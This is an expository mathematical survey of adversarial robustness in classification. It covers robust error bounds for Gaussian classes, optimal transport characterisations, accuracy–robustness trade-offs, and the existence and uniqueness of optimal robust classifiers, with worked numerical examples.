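A linear classifier returns the sign of wᵀx for some weight vector w. To make it misclassify an input of class +1, the attacker has to lower wᵀx to zero or below. The largest decrease a permitted change can cause is β‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\*, the dual norm of w, is the largest value of wᵀz over z in B. For ℓ2 attacks, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. For ℓ∞ attacks, it is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can change every coordinate by β in whichever direction lowers wᵀx.

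On class +1, wᵀx is normal with mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣw. The classifier's robust error is the probability that wᵀx is at most β‖w‖\*, so

R(w) = Q( (wᵀμ − β‖w‖\*) / √(wᵀΣw) )

Now let z\* be the attacker's best shift, let y = μ − z\*, and choose the weights w = Σ⁻¹y. This is the best classifier for the shifted classes, and one has to check that no other attack hurts it more than the shift does. Since z\* is the point of the convex set βB nearest to μ, no small step from z\* towards another point of the set can reduce the distance. Differentiating the squared distance turns this into the condition wᵀz ≤ wᵀz\* for every permitted z. In other words, z\* is already the change that lowers wᵀx the most, and wᵀz\* = β‖w‖\*. Therefore

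wᵀμ − β‖w‖\* = wᵀ(μ − z\*) = yᵀΣ⁻¹y = α\*²

and √(wᵀΣw) = α\*. Dividing gives R(w) = Q(α\*), which is the lower bound. (If α\* is 0, any classifier that always gives the same answer matches the bound of ½.)

The middle step relies on convexity, which guarantees that the shift that brings the classes closest together is also the worst change for the classifier trained against it. Bhagoji and colleagues present the two halves of the proof as a pair of dual optimisation problems within a more general theorem that treats the attack as a transport problem.

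### Twenty-six coordinates

For an ℓ∞ attack with Σ = I, meaning independent coordinates of variance 1, the best shift has an explicit form. If all the μ_i are nonnegative,

z_i = min(μ_i, β)

The attacker reduces each coordinate of the mean by β, or to zero if the coordinate is smaller than β. The best weights are the reduced means, w_i = μ_i − min(μ_i, β), so the classifier ignores every coordinate whose mean is at most β.

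Suppose the mean μ has one coordinate equal to 1 and twenty-five equal to 0.2, and let β = 0.2. The squared length of μ is 1 + 25 × 0.04 = 2, so the lowest possible error without an attack is Q(√2) ≈ 0.079. The twenty-five weak coordinates together carry as much information as the strong one.

The shift reduces the strong first coordinate of the mean to 0.8 and all the others to 0. Each weak coordinate then has the same distribution in both classes and is independent of the other coordinates, so it gives a classifier no information about the class. A classifier that returns the sign of the first coordinate attains the optimal robust error, Q(0.8) = 0.212.

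The ordinary optimal classifier uses μ itself as its weights. These sum to 1 + 25 × 0.2 = 6, so the attacker can lower wᵀx by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which reduces its mean from 2 to 0.8. Each coordinate changes by only a fifth of a standard deviation, but the classifier adds up the weighted changes in all 26 coordinates. The robust error is Q(0.8/√2) = 0.286.

The table adds the classifier that is optimal at half the budget, which keeps the weak coordinates but gives them less weight.

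| Weight on the strong coordinate | Weight on each weak one | Error without attack | Robust error at β = 0.1 | Robust error at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.161 | 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.152 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.184 | 0.212 |

Each classifier is the best of the three in one column. A designer who wants the lowest error under the full attack has to accept twice the error when nobody attacks. Only a classifier that drops the weak coordinates attains the optimal robust error, so more data or a larger network would not remove this conflict. Preparing for the wrong budget also raises the error. At β = 0.5, the ordinary optimal classifier errs on 76% of attacked inputs, while a classifier using only the first coordinate would err on 31%.

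Each additional unit of budget does less damage once the weak coordinates are gone. Raising β from 0 to 0.2 reduces α\* from 1.41 to 0.8, but raising β from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces α\* only to 0.6.

### Where the trade-off comes from

Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between the data's norm and the attacker's norm. If B is the unit ball of the Σ-norm, the permitted change nearest to μ points in the same direction as μ, so α\* = ‖μ‖_Σ − β and the same classifier is optimal at every budget. This holds for an ℓ2 attack on classes with Σ = I. In the example with 26 coordinates, an ℓ2 attacker with budget 1.02 can make every change that the ℓ∞ attacker could, and many more. The optimal robust error rises to 0.347, but the ordinary optimal classifier attains it.

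The weak coordinates help with ordinary classification but are worthless under an ℓ∞ attack. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on the limit set on the attacker as well as on the data. Ilyas and colleagues made a similar observation about non-robust features at the same time.

An ℓ2 attack produces the same conflict when the coordinates have different variances. The best weights are then (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. Kumano points out that τ acts like the penalty in ridge regression, a standard method for keeping the weights of a linear model small. Suppose one coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both are equally informative, but the ordinary optimal classifier gives the second ten times the weight of the first because its variance is so much smaller. For the same reason, a change of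 a given size moves the second coordinate by ten times as many standard deviations. At a budget of 0.122, the best weights are nearly equal, and the optimal robust error is 0.178, compared with 0.292 for the ordinary classifier.

Kumano used this formula to test whether a linear transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models, can learn to be robust on tasks it has not seen. The network receives labelled, unaltered examples of a new two-class Gaussian task in its input and must classify an attacked example without changing its parameters. The tasks are random rotations of one another. If the network has enough layers and its training included attacks, its excess risk over the optimal robust error goes to zero as the numbers of training tasks and examples grow. With standard training, a fixed excess remains no matter how much data there is, unless the ordinary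 and robust classifiers are the same.

In simulations with 100 coordinates, a ten-layer model trained on attacked inputs came very close to the optimal robust error. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with the usual form of attention on pairs of photograph classes. On Caltech-256, a collection of labelled photographs, training on attacked inputs raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. Nobody knows the optimal accuracies for those photographs, so the experiment shows a trade-off between two training methods but cannot establish that a better classifier would face one.

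### Classes of unequal size

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, let class +1 make up a share s of the inputs and kept Σ = I. For an ℓ2 attack with budget β below the length of μ, they proved that the best classifier answers +1 when

(1 − β/‖μ‖)·μᵀx > q/2, with q = ln((1 − s)/s)

This is the ordinary optimal classifier for means that lie closer together. When the classes are equally common, q is 0 and the factor in front has no effect. Otherwise, the attack moves the boundary further towards the rarer class.

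Dobriban and colleagues plot the case ‖μ‖ = 1, s = 0.2 and β = 0.5. Here the ordinary optimal threshold along the direction of μ is 0.69, and the robust one is 1.39.

| Threshold | Error without attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.112 | 0.208 |
| 1.39 | 0.137 | 0.186 |

A classifier that always answers −1 has an error of 0.2 with or without an attack, so it does better under attack than the ordinary optimal classifier. The optimal robust classifier does only slightly better than that, and it does so by almost always answering −1. Under attack it errs on 81% of inputs from the rare class, +1, and 3% of inputs from class −1.

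An ℓ∞ attack that erases weak features makes this worse. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) works out an example with unequal classes in which some features are stronger than the attack budget and others are weaker. The best robust linear classifier drops all the weaker ones. If class +1 made up a fifth of the inputs in the 26-coordinate example, the optimal threshold's shift towards that class would grow from 0.49 to 0.87 standard deviations.

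Dobriban and colleagues proved their theorem on two classes without the translation attack. They took an arbitrary classifier and, for each class, replaced the region where it errs with a half-space of the same probability. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, this never raises the robust error. The two half-spaces must also fit together into one classifier. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that a likelihood ratio test is the most powerful test at a given rate of false alarms, shows that they cover the whole space. If they overlap, shrinking them to remove the overlap only reduces the errors.

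The proof also shows that for every classifier there is a linear one, with weights μ, that does at least as well both with and without an attack. Varying the threshold while keeping these weights fixed therefore gives the best possible combinations of ordinary and robust error.

The translation attack alone is enough to find the optimal robust error for every budget set of the kind that Bhagoji and colleagues consider. The classifier keeps the weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z\*) and answers +1 when wᵀx exceeds a threshold c. For any c, the most damaging change lowers wᵀx by wᵀz\* on class +1 and raises it by the same amount on class −1, exactly as the fixed shift does, so the classifier's robust error equals its ordinary error on the shifted classes. When c = q/2, it is the Bayes classifier for those classes, and the bounds match. For ℓ∞ attacks, Dobriban and colleagues found the same classifier but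 proved it optimal only among linear classifiers, except when μ has a single nonzero coordinate. The shift argument proves it optimal among all classifiers.

### A third class in the middle

A third class causes difficulty. Dobriban and colleagues studied ℓ2 attacks on three Gaussian classes placed on a line, with the third, class 0, between the other two. Without an attack, the best classifier is an interval classifier, which outputs −1 below one threshold, +1 above another and 0 in between.

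A middle interval narrower than 2β is useless under attack. Every input in it is within β of a threshold, so the attacker can always push class 0 inputs out, while the interval still causes errors on inputs of the outer classes. The best interval classifier therefore has either a middle interval wider than 2β or none. For example, suppose the means are −1, 0 and 1, the budget is 0.3 and the outer classes are equally common. If class 0 makes up less than about 41% of the inputs, the best classifier ignores it and puts both thresholds at 0. Just above that share, the best thresholds jump to about −1.37 and 1.37. Without an attack, they move apart gradually as that share grows.

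Dobriban and colleagues conjectured that the best interval classifier is also the best of all classifiers. They proved this in two special cases, using a different method for each, and showed why neither method extends beyond its case.

The first method again uses isoperimetry, and it works for "ignore/separate" classifiers, which either never answer 0 or keep the regions for +1 and −1 more than 2β apart. For any such classifier, some interval classifier has no larger robust error on any of the three classes. The separation matters for class 0, where the attacker can cause an error on any input within β of either region. With a gap of more than 2β, the two regions don't overlap even after each is expanded by β, so their probabilities can be added and each treated on its own.

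Outside this family, such an interval classifier need not exist. With the same means and budget, and class 0 making up half the inputs, their counterexample assigns class −1 below 1, class +1 from 1 to 2.15, class 0 from 2.15 to 4, and class +1 above 4. Its robust errors are 0.045 on class −1, 0.993 on class 0 and 0.815 on class +1. An interval classifier needs a lower threshold of at least 1.00 to do as well on class −1 and an upper threshold of at most 1.60 to do as well on class +1. The interval between these thresholds is narrower than 0.6, so the classifier errs on every attacked input of class 0, giving a robust error of 1 compared with the counterexample's 0.993.

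This shows that the method of proof fails, but it does not disprove the conjecture. The odd classifier has an overall robust error of 0.711, compared with 0.495 for the best interval classifier, which does worse on both outer classes but far better on the common middle class.

The second method is translation, which Dan, Wei and Ravikumar used for two classes in 2020. The attacker moves both outer classes inwards by β and leaves class 0 where it is. If class 0 is rare enough, the Bayes classifier for the shifted classes never predicts it. That classifier's robust error on the original classes then equals the lower bound, so it is optimal among all classifiers. With means −1, 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.3, this holds when class 0 makes up at most about 28% of the inputs. Among interval classifiers, never predicting class 0 remains the best choice up to 41%.

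Three equally common classes fall between those limits. The classifier that ignores class 0 has a robust error of 0.495, but no choice of three shifts gives a Bayes error above 0.486. (Dobriban and colleagues use this example to show that translation fails. They give 0.56 as the error of the best interval classifier, which is the value for the one that keeps class 0. Their conclusion holds with the lower value too, though by a much smaller margin.)

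The bound is weak here because the attack is a translation, not because it is fixed in advance. A translation moves all inputs of class 0 in the same direction, although there is another class on each side. If the attacker instead moves inputs of class 0 that are above zero to the right by 0.3, and those below zero to the left by 0.3, the bound rises to 0.493. By moving some of them less, the attacker can ensure that inputs of class 0 nowhere outnumber those of the nearer outer class. The Bayes classifier then never needs to predict class 0, and the bound is 0.495. The conjecture is true in at least this instance.

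Dobriban and colleagues do not expect interval classifiers to be optimal when the three means don't lie on a line. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (2023) numerically compares the optimal loss for three Gaussian classes in the plane with the loss of a simple classifier, which either divides the plane into three sectors or assigns every point to the same class. The two losses match at small budgets and start to differ at a budget of about 2.5 when each class has variance 0.05, and at about 2.3 when the variance is 0.5.

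### Several clusters in each class

Linear classifiers can also be suboptimal with only two classes, if each class consists of several Gaussian clusters. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) studied K equally common clusters in D dimensions, some belonging to class +1 and the rest to class −1. The cluster centres are orthonormal, so each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Within a cluster, every coordinate has variance σ²/D.

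They proved that the largest ℓ2 attack a classifier can withstand has a radius of √2/2, or about 0.707. At that radius, every classifier has a robust error of at least the share of clusters in the smaller class. Any two centres are √2 apart, so a translation attack can pair each cluster of the smaller class with a different cluster of the other class and move both by √2/2 to their midpoint. The two clusters then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong on half of their inputs. With 12 positive and 8 negative clusters, this gives an error of at least 0.4, which is also the error of always answering +1.

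Slightly below that radius, robust classification is almost perfect. The ordinary Bayes classifier for this mixture essentially finds the nearest cluster centre and returns its label. Min and Vidal showed that it withstands attacks of radius (√2 − ν)/2 except with probability at most

2K·exp(−Dν²/(64σ²))

for any ν that is not extremely small. In 2,000 dimensions, with 20 clusters and σ = 0.1, it has a robust error of at most 1.6% at radius 0.682. The noise spreads over so many dimensions that very little of it points from one centre towards another. There is no trade-off here, since the classifier with the lowest ordinary error is also nearly the most robust.

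But that classifier isn't linear. A flat boundary that separates the 12 positive centres from the 8 negative ones must pass within about 0.23 of at least one centre. This limit is half the distance between the two class averages, and it shrinks as the number of clusters grows.

Trained networks tend to have the same weakness. Frei and colleagues showed in 2023 that trained two-layer networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, are vulnerable to attacks of radius on the order of 1/√K on such data, although much more robust networks of the same kind exist. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, attributed this to the network's failure to learn the separate clusters. *Feature Averaging* (2024) supports that explanation with an analysis of gradient descent in which the neurons learn averages of the cluster centres.

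In both papers, Min and Vidal remedy this by changing the activation. The new activation raises the positive part of a neuron's input to a power p and rescales the result, so a neuron responds weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. In the 2025 paper they proved that for p > 2, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) finds a nearly optimal robust classifier without training on attacked inputs. Early in training, each neuron turns towards the centre it was closest to at the start, whereas with ReLU it would turn towards the class average. The weights then grow until the network approximates the nearest-centre rule. With probability close to 1, the resulting network withstands attacks of radius √2/2 minus a term of order σ^(2/p), up to logarithmic factors.

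The theorem has several conditions:

- The variance σ² must be small enough, and both the dimension and the number of examples per cluster must be at least of order 1/σ², up to logarithmic factors. The number of examples also has an upper limit, which is exponential in 1/σ².
- Every cluster must supply the same number of training examples, and training must minimise the squared error and stop within a certain period.
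- The initial weights must be tiny, of order σ^(8K), and the two layers must start in balance.
- For each cluster centre, at least one neuron of the right sign must start out closer to it than to the other centres of its class, and no neuron may start near the border between two centres.

Some of these conditions are far from practice. With 20 clusters and σ = 0.1, the initial weights would be of order 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Random initialisation also violates the last condition in high dimensions, because a random direction is almost equally far from all the centres. Min and Vidal acknowledge this and report that training from random weights still reached the robust classifier in their experiments.

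With 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, their network with p = 3 came close to the optimal radius. An ordinary ReLU network, a deeper, four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier all fell well short.

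## The general theorem for two classes: pairing inputs that can be confused

A translation moves every input of a class in the same direction, so it is a poor attack when the other class lies on several sides. Bhagoji and colleagues showed that, for two classes, one can find the best attack of any form by pairing inputs of one class with inputs of the other so that the attacker can make the two inputs identical in as many pairs as possible.

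An input x of class +1 and an input x′ of class −1 are in conflict if the attacker can turn both into the same input, which means that N(x) and N(x′) overlap. A classifier gives that common input only one label, so it must err on x or on x′. Let a pair cost 0 if it is in conflict and 1 if it is not. A coupling of the two classes pairs a random input of one with a random input of the other without changing how either class is distributed, and its average cost is the probability that the pair is not in conflict. Let C be the lowest average cost of any coupling. If the classes are equally likely, then

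R\* = (1 − C)/2

Finding the best coupling is an optimal transport problem. With no attack, only identical inputs are in conflict, so C is the total variation distance and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error.

### Six points on a line

Suppose class +1 contains the inputs 0, 2 and 5, class −1 contains 1, 3 and 9, and all six are equally likely. The attacker may shift an input by up to 0.5, so two inputs from different classes conflict if they are at most 1 apart. The conflicts are 0 with 1, 2 with 1, and 2 with 3.

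The best pairing matches 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 at cost 0, and 5 with 9 at cost 1. The average cost is C = 1/3, so the optimal robust error is (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3. The attack moves 0 and 1 to 0.5, moves 2 and 3 to 2.5, and leaves 5 and 9 in place. The classes are equally common at 0.5 and 2.5, so any classifier errs on half the inputs there, which is two of the six. Matching 2 with 1 instead leaves no other pair that can be confused, and the bound drops to 1/6.

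A classifier that answers +1 below 7 and −1 from 7 upwards attains 1/3. It errs on 1 and 3, and no shift of 0.5 makes it err on the other four inputs. It is not the only optimal classifier.

| Classifier | Inputs lost under attack | Error without attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 below 7, otherwise −1 | 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| +1 between 4 and 7, otherwise −1 | 0 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Label of the nearest of the six inputs | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1/3 |

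(In the last row, a tie at 0.5 gets the label of 0, and a tie at 2.5 gets the label of 3.) All three are equally good under attack, but only the last makes no errors when there is no attack.

### Proof for finitely many inputs

Suppose each class has n equally likely inputs, and a line joins every two inputs in conflict. A matching is a set of lines that share no endpoints, and a cover is a set of inputs that includes at least one endpoint of every line.

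The attacker can fool any classifier on at least one end of every line, so the inputs on which it can be fooled form a cover. Conversely, any cover yields a classifier that can be fooled at most on the inputs in the cover. This classifier answers +1 on N(x) for every x of class +1 outside the cover, and −1 everywhere else. It is therefore right on all of N(x) for each such x. It is also right on all of N(x′) for each x′ of class −1 outside the cover, because if N(x′) overlapped one of the sets N(x), a line would join x and x′, and neither end would be in the cover. The least possible number of errors is therefore the size of the smallest cover.

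The König–Egerváry theorem states that in a graph whose lines run only between two groups, the smallest cover and the largest matching have the same size, M, so R\* = M/(2n). Every coupling of n equally likely inputs with n others is an average of one-to-one pairings, so some one-to-one pairing attains the minimum, C. In that pairing, n − M of the n pairs count as 1 and the rest count as 0. Therefore C = 1 − M/n and R\* = (1 − C)/2.

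The proof of the König–Egerváry theorem also constructs the classifier. A search starts from the inputs of class +1 that the largest matching leaves unpaired. It follows every line from these to class −1, then follows lines of the matching back to class +1, and repeats until it reaches no new inputs. Every input of class −1 that it reaches is paired, since otherwise swapping the matched and unmatched lines along the path would enlarge the matching. The cover consists of the inputs of class −1 that the search reached and the inputs of class +1 that it did not reach. This set covers every line and contains exactly one end of each line in the matching, so its size is M.

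In the six-point example, the search starts at 5 and ends there, because 5 has no conflicts. The cover is 0 and 2, which gives the second classifier in the table. Starting the search from 9, in the other class, gives the first classifier.

### From attacks to couplings, and from classifiers to dual solutions

For general distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues relate the two sides of the game to the two sides of the transport problem.

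For any attack strategy, let q₊ and q₋ be the distributions of the altered inputs from the two classes. One can pair draws from q₊ and q₋ so that they differ with probability TV(q₊, q₋). Tracing each altered input back to its original gives a coupling of the original classes. Whenever two altered inputs are equal, their originals are in conflict, so this coupling has cost at most TV(q₊, q₋). Therefore C ≤ TV(q₊, q₋).

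A coupling also defines an attack. Given x, the attacker draws a partner x′ from the coupling and, if the two are in conflict, moves x to a point that both can reach. The attacker treats inputs of the other class the same way and leaves all remaining inputs unchanged. The total variation distance between the altered classes is then at most the cost of the coupling, so the minimum-cost coupling gives an attack with distance C and Bayes error (1 − C)/2. The translation attack on Gaussian classes is a special case.

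On the classifier's side, the transport problem has a dual, in which one looks for two functions f and g with

g(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′) for every x and x′

that make the average of g over class −1 minus the average of f over class +1 as large as possible. Here c is the cost of a pair. Averaging the inequality over any coupling shows that this difference never exceeds C. To get such functions from a classifier h, set f(x) = 1 if the attacker can fool h on x and 0 if not, and set g(x′) = 1 if h is right everywhere in N(x′) and 0 if not. The inequality could fail only if h were right throughout both N(x) and N(x′) while the two sets overlapped, which is impossible. The difference of the averages is 1 − 2R(h), so 1 − 2R(h) ≤ C. Altogether,

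B(P_a) ≤ (1 − C)/2 ≤ R(h)

for every attack a and classifier h.

The theorem also shows that some classifier reaches the middle value. The proof uses the same chains of alternating steps as the finite case, starting from the cost-1 pairs of an optimal coupling. It requires that the inputs form a complete separable metric space, that each N(x) be nonempty and closed, and that N(x) not expand abruptly as x moves.

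When the budget is a distance ε, Dohmatob and, independently, Pydi and Jog put C in a form that mentions only sets:

C = sup over closed sets U of [P₊(U) − P₋(U widened by 2ε)]

Here P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of the two classes. U can be read as the set of class +1 inputs that a classifier gets right under attack. The classifier must then get every class −1 input within 2ε of U wrong under attack. In the six-point example, the sets {5}, {0, 5} and {0, 2, 5} all give 1/3 and correspond to the three classifiers in the table.

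If one class is more common, some of it must remain unpaired. Pydi and Jog extended the theorem to this case, which *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) treats as a problem of optimal partial transport. The optimal robust error is now the largest total probability that can be paired at no cost, with each input weighted by the probability of its class. If class +1 is twice as common as class −1 in the six-point example, each input of class +1 has probability 2/9 and each input of class −1 has probability 1/9. All of 1 can be paired with half of 0, and all of 3 with half of 2, so the optimal robust error is 2/9. Only the first classifier in the table still attains it. The others have robust errors of 4/9 and 1/3.

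### Why randomised classifiers do not help

Transport problems can have dual solutions with fractional values, which would correspond to a classifier that answers +1 with some probability. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that functions with values 0 and 1 always suffice here, so a deterministic classifier attains R\*.

A direct argument also shows that randomising cannot lower the robust error with two classes. Suppose a randomised classifier answers +1 at z with probability p(z), and the attacker knows p but not the outcome of each draw. On an input x of class +1, the attacker can raise the probability of an error to 1 minus the smallest value of p on N(x). Now draw a single number t uniformly between 0 and 1, show it to the attacker, and answer +1 wherever p(z) exceeds t. The attacker can fool this deterministic classifier on x exactly when t is at least the smallest value of p on N(x), which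 again has probability 1 minus that value. For an input of class −1, both probabilities equal the largest value of p on N(x). Averaged over t, the deterministic classifiers therefore have the same robust error as the randomised one, so at least one of them does no worse. With three or more classes, a single threshold no longer separates the labels, and randomised classifiers can be strictly better.

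### Bounds from an imperfect pairing

Any coupling, optimal or not, gives a lower bound on the error of every classifier. Dohmatob used this to derive explicit bounds from limited knowledge of the classes, such as their covariance matrices or how quickly their tails decay.

A simple bound of this type pairs the inputs independently. Let m₊ and m₋ be the class means, and let v₊ and v₋ be the total variances, summed over all coordinates. The average squared distance between paired inputs is ‖m₊ − m₋‖² + v₊ + v₋. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a distance above 2ε is at most this number divided by 4ε², so for an ℓ2 attack

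R\* ≥ ½ (1 − (‖m₊ − m₋‖² + v₊ + v₋)/(4ε²))

If the means are 2 apart and each class has total variance 1, a budget of 2 forces an error of at least 0.31, whatever the shapes of the distributions. But in high dimensions, independent pairing gives a weak bound. With 10,000 coordinates of variance 1, the bound is zero or negative until the budget exceeds about 71. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, shifting both to the midpoint between their means makes them identical. This takes a budget of half the distance between the means, which can be far less than 71.

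Dohmatob also states an inequality for general attack models, which counts a pair as confusable only if the attacker can turn one input directly into the other. The resulting bound can be much weaker than one that lets the attacker move both inputs. In the six-point example, no input can reach another with a shift of 0.5, so the direct version gives a bound of zero instead of 1/3. For a distance budget ε, counting all pairs within 2ε fixes this, but it is correct only if every two points have a midpoint. Suppose all distinct inputs are at distance 1 from each other and the budget is 0.5. The attacker can't change anything, yet every pair lies within 2ε, so the formula would wrongly give an error of ½. Euclidean space has midpoints, so the problem doesn't arise there.

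For a finite set of inputs, a standard matching algorithm finds the optimal coupling. Bhagoji and colleagues computed bounds for image datasets in the paper that proved the theorem. Dohmatob concludes from the theory that practitioners should train normally on data altered by an attack, instead of using adversarial training, which recomputes the attack as the classifier changes. But a classifier that does well on the altered data must still be checked against other attacks. After the best attack on the six points, for example, all inputs lie at 0.5, 2.5, 5 and 9. A classifier can have the lowest possible error on these inputs and still answer −1 at 4.9, in which case the attacker could also fool it on 5.

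### Definitions that agree, and some that do not

With continuous distributions, the definition of the attacker needs care. The robust error in the first section lets the attacker pick the worst point near each input. Other definitions give the attacker a fixed map from inputs to altered inputs, or a random rule. Still others let the attacker replace each class distribution with any distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε, meaning that some coupling of the two distributions moves inputs by at most ε with probability 1. Pydi and Jog proved that for the 0-1 loss these definitions give the same robust error whenever the classifier's regions are Borel sets. The difficult step is showing that the attacker's choices at individual inputs can be combined into one measurable rule.

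A definition that avoids the measurability problem counts an input as lost if its distance from the wrong region is at most ε, even if no point of the region is within ε of it. Pydi and Jog showed that this makes no difference when both classes have densities, but it matters for the six points. Under this definition, the nearest-input classifier also loses 0 and 3, because each lies exactly 0.5 from an open region with the wrong label. Its robust error becomes 2/3, although the attacker can fool it on only two inputs.

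### Existence of an optimal classifier and an optimal attack

Without an attack, the best classifier assigns each point its more likely label, and each point can be treated separately. This fails under attack because the loss at an input depends on the labels assigned throughout its neighbourhood. There might even be no best classifier, only a sequence of better and better ones with increasingly complicated decision regions.

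*On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives general conditions under which an adversarial Bayes classifier exists. One of its tools modifies the region A where a classifier answers +1. It removes a point z from A if every closed ball of radius ε containing z also contains a point outside A. Changing the answer at z to −1 cannot create a new error on class +1, because the attacker could already fool the classifier on every input within ε of z, and it may remove errors on class −1. Removing all such points therefore never raises the robust error, and the remaining region cannot be arbitrarily thin. The extended version covers every norm and corrects two mistakes in the original conference paper, one of them about measurability.

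Pydi and Jog proved the existence of an optimal attack as well, by connecting the problem with the work of Huber and Strassen. For a class distribution μ, let v(A) = μ(A^ε), where A^ε is A widened by ε. This is the largest probability that the attacker can give A. Widening a union gives the union of the widened sets, and widening an intersection gives a set inside the intersection of the widened sets. It follows that

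v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

which is Huber and Strassen's condition for a least favourable pair. In Euclidean space, an optimal attack and an optimal classifier therefore exist for any two distributions, any class proportions and any budget, and together they form a saddle point. Neither side loses by moving first. This result depends on a hard budget. For an attacker who instead pays a penalty for the changes, earlier work had shown that such an equilibrium need not exist.

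It follows that an optimal attack is the strongest possible attack against every optimal classifier. In *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed proved similar results for the smooth losses used in training. They suggest this might explain why an altered input that fools one network often fools another. However, the theorem concerns functions that minimise the adversarial risk exactly, and many transfer experiments used networks that had only ordinary training.

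### When there is more than one optimal classifier

The inequality for v also implies that if A and B are the +1 regions of two optimal classifiers, then A ∪ B and A ∩ B are optimal too, since their robust errors add up to at most 2R\*. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) describes a smallest and a largest optimal region, which come from a function that acts as the probability of label +1 after an optimal attack. The smallest region is where this function exceeds ½, and the largest is where it is at least ½.

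Some differences between optimal classifiers are harmless. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, calls two of them equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel region between their intersection and their union is optimal too. The classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense. For distributions with densities and a positive budget, Frank proved that this is the same as either of two conditions:

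- All optimal classifiers have the same robust error on class −1 (or, equivalently, on class +1).
- After some optimal attack, the probability of landing where both labels are equally likely is zero.

The six points have no densities, but they show how both conditions can fail. The optimal classifiers lose different numbers of inputs from class −1, and the optimal attack creates ties at 0.5 and 2.5.

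In one dimension, Frank also gives a procedure for finding all optimal classifiers when the densities are continuous. Up to degeneracy, the regions consist of intervals longer than 2ε. At a point b where the answer changes from +1 on the left to −1 on the right, the densities, weighted by class probability, must satisfy

p₊(b − ε) = p₋(b + ε)

because moving b slightly to the right saves inputs of class +1 near b − ε and loses inputs of class −1 near b + ε. One solves this equation and its mirror image, forms all the candidate regions and compares their robust errors.

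For example, if both classes are equally likely and normal with mean 0, with variance 1 for class +1 and variance 4 for class −1, the best classifier without an attack predicts +1 when |x| is below 1.36. With an attack budget of 0.5, the best threshold rises to 2.35, an increase of almost twice the budget.

| Limit on \|x\| | Error without attack | Robust error at budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 0.339 | 0.519 |
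| 2.35 | 0.389 | 0.455 |

Under attack, the ordinary classifier does worse than guessing. The optimal classifier in this example is unique at every budget, whereas with two normal distributions of equal variance and different means, it is unique only when the budget is below half the distance between the means.

There can also be more than one optimal robust classifier at every positive budget. Let inputs be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the label be +1 with probability ¼ to the left of zero and ¾ to the right. Without an attack, the best threshold is zero. For a budget ε of up to 1/3, every threshold from −ε to ε is optimal, with a robust error of ¼ + ¾ε. With a budget of 0.2, thresholds at 0 and 0.2 both have a robust error of 0.4, but their errors without an attack are 0.25 and 0.30. A designer can therefore lose less ordinary accuracy by choosing carefully among the optimal robust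 classifiers.

Kim and Kwon proved uniqueness for two classes with densities and connected supports, as a step towards confidence statements about robust error. Their proof uses the regularity of the attacker's cost function. Under a hard budget, the cost jumps from zero to infinity, so it lacks that regularity, and the uniform example shows that uniqueness can then fail.

### Training with a surrogate loss

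Multiple optimal classifiers also cause a problem in training. The 0-1 loss gives an optimiser no useful gradient, so a network instead learns a real-valued score s(x), whose sign is the predicted class. It does this by minimising a surrogate loss φ(y·s(x)), which decreases as the score moves towards the correct side. Adversarial training takes the largest value of this loss over N(x) for each input x and minimises the average over the data. A loss is adversarially consistent for a distribution if the robust error always approaches R\* as this average approaches its minimum.

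Without an attack, a convex loss is consistent for every distribution as long as it has a negative slope at zero. Under attack, no convex loss is. Frank and Niles-Weed proved in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) that a loss is adversarially consistent for all distributions exactly when some score t satisfies

½(φ(t) + φ(−t)) < φ(0)

If φ is convex, the left side is at least φ(0), so the condition excludes the hinge loss max(1 − t, 0), the logistic loss and the exponential loss.

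Meunier and colleagues give a counterexample. Both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius ε around the origin, so R\* is ½. The score is 1/n everywhere except at the origin, where it is −1/n. The attacker can move every input with label +1 to the origin and every input with label −1 to some other point, so the robust error is 1 for every n. But the surrogate loss hardly depends on the sign of a score this close to zero. The surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0), the lowest value that a convex loss can have here.

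The ρ-margin loss avoids this problem. It equals 1 for scores below zero, falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ, and stays at 0 for higher scores. Since the ρ-margin loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss and its optimal adversarial risk is also R\*, a classifier's robust error exceeds R\* by no more than the classifier's surrogate risk does. However, the loss is harder to minimise because it isn't convex and is flat for badly misclassified inputs.

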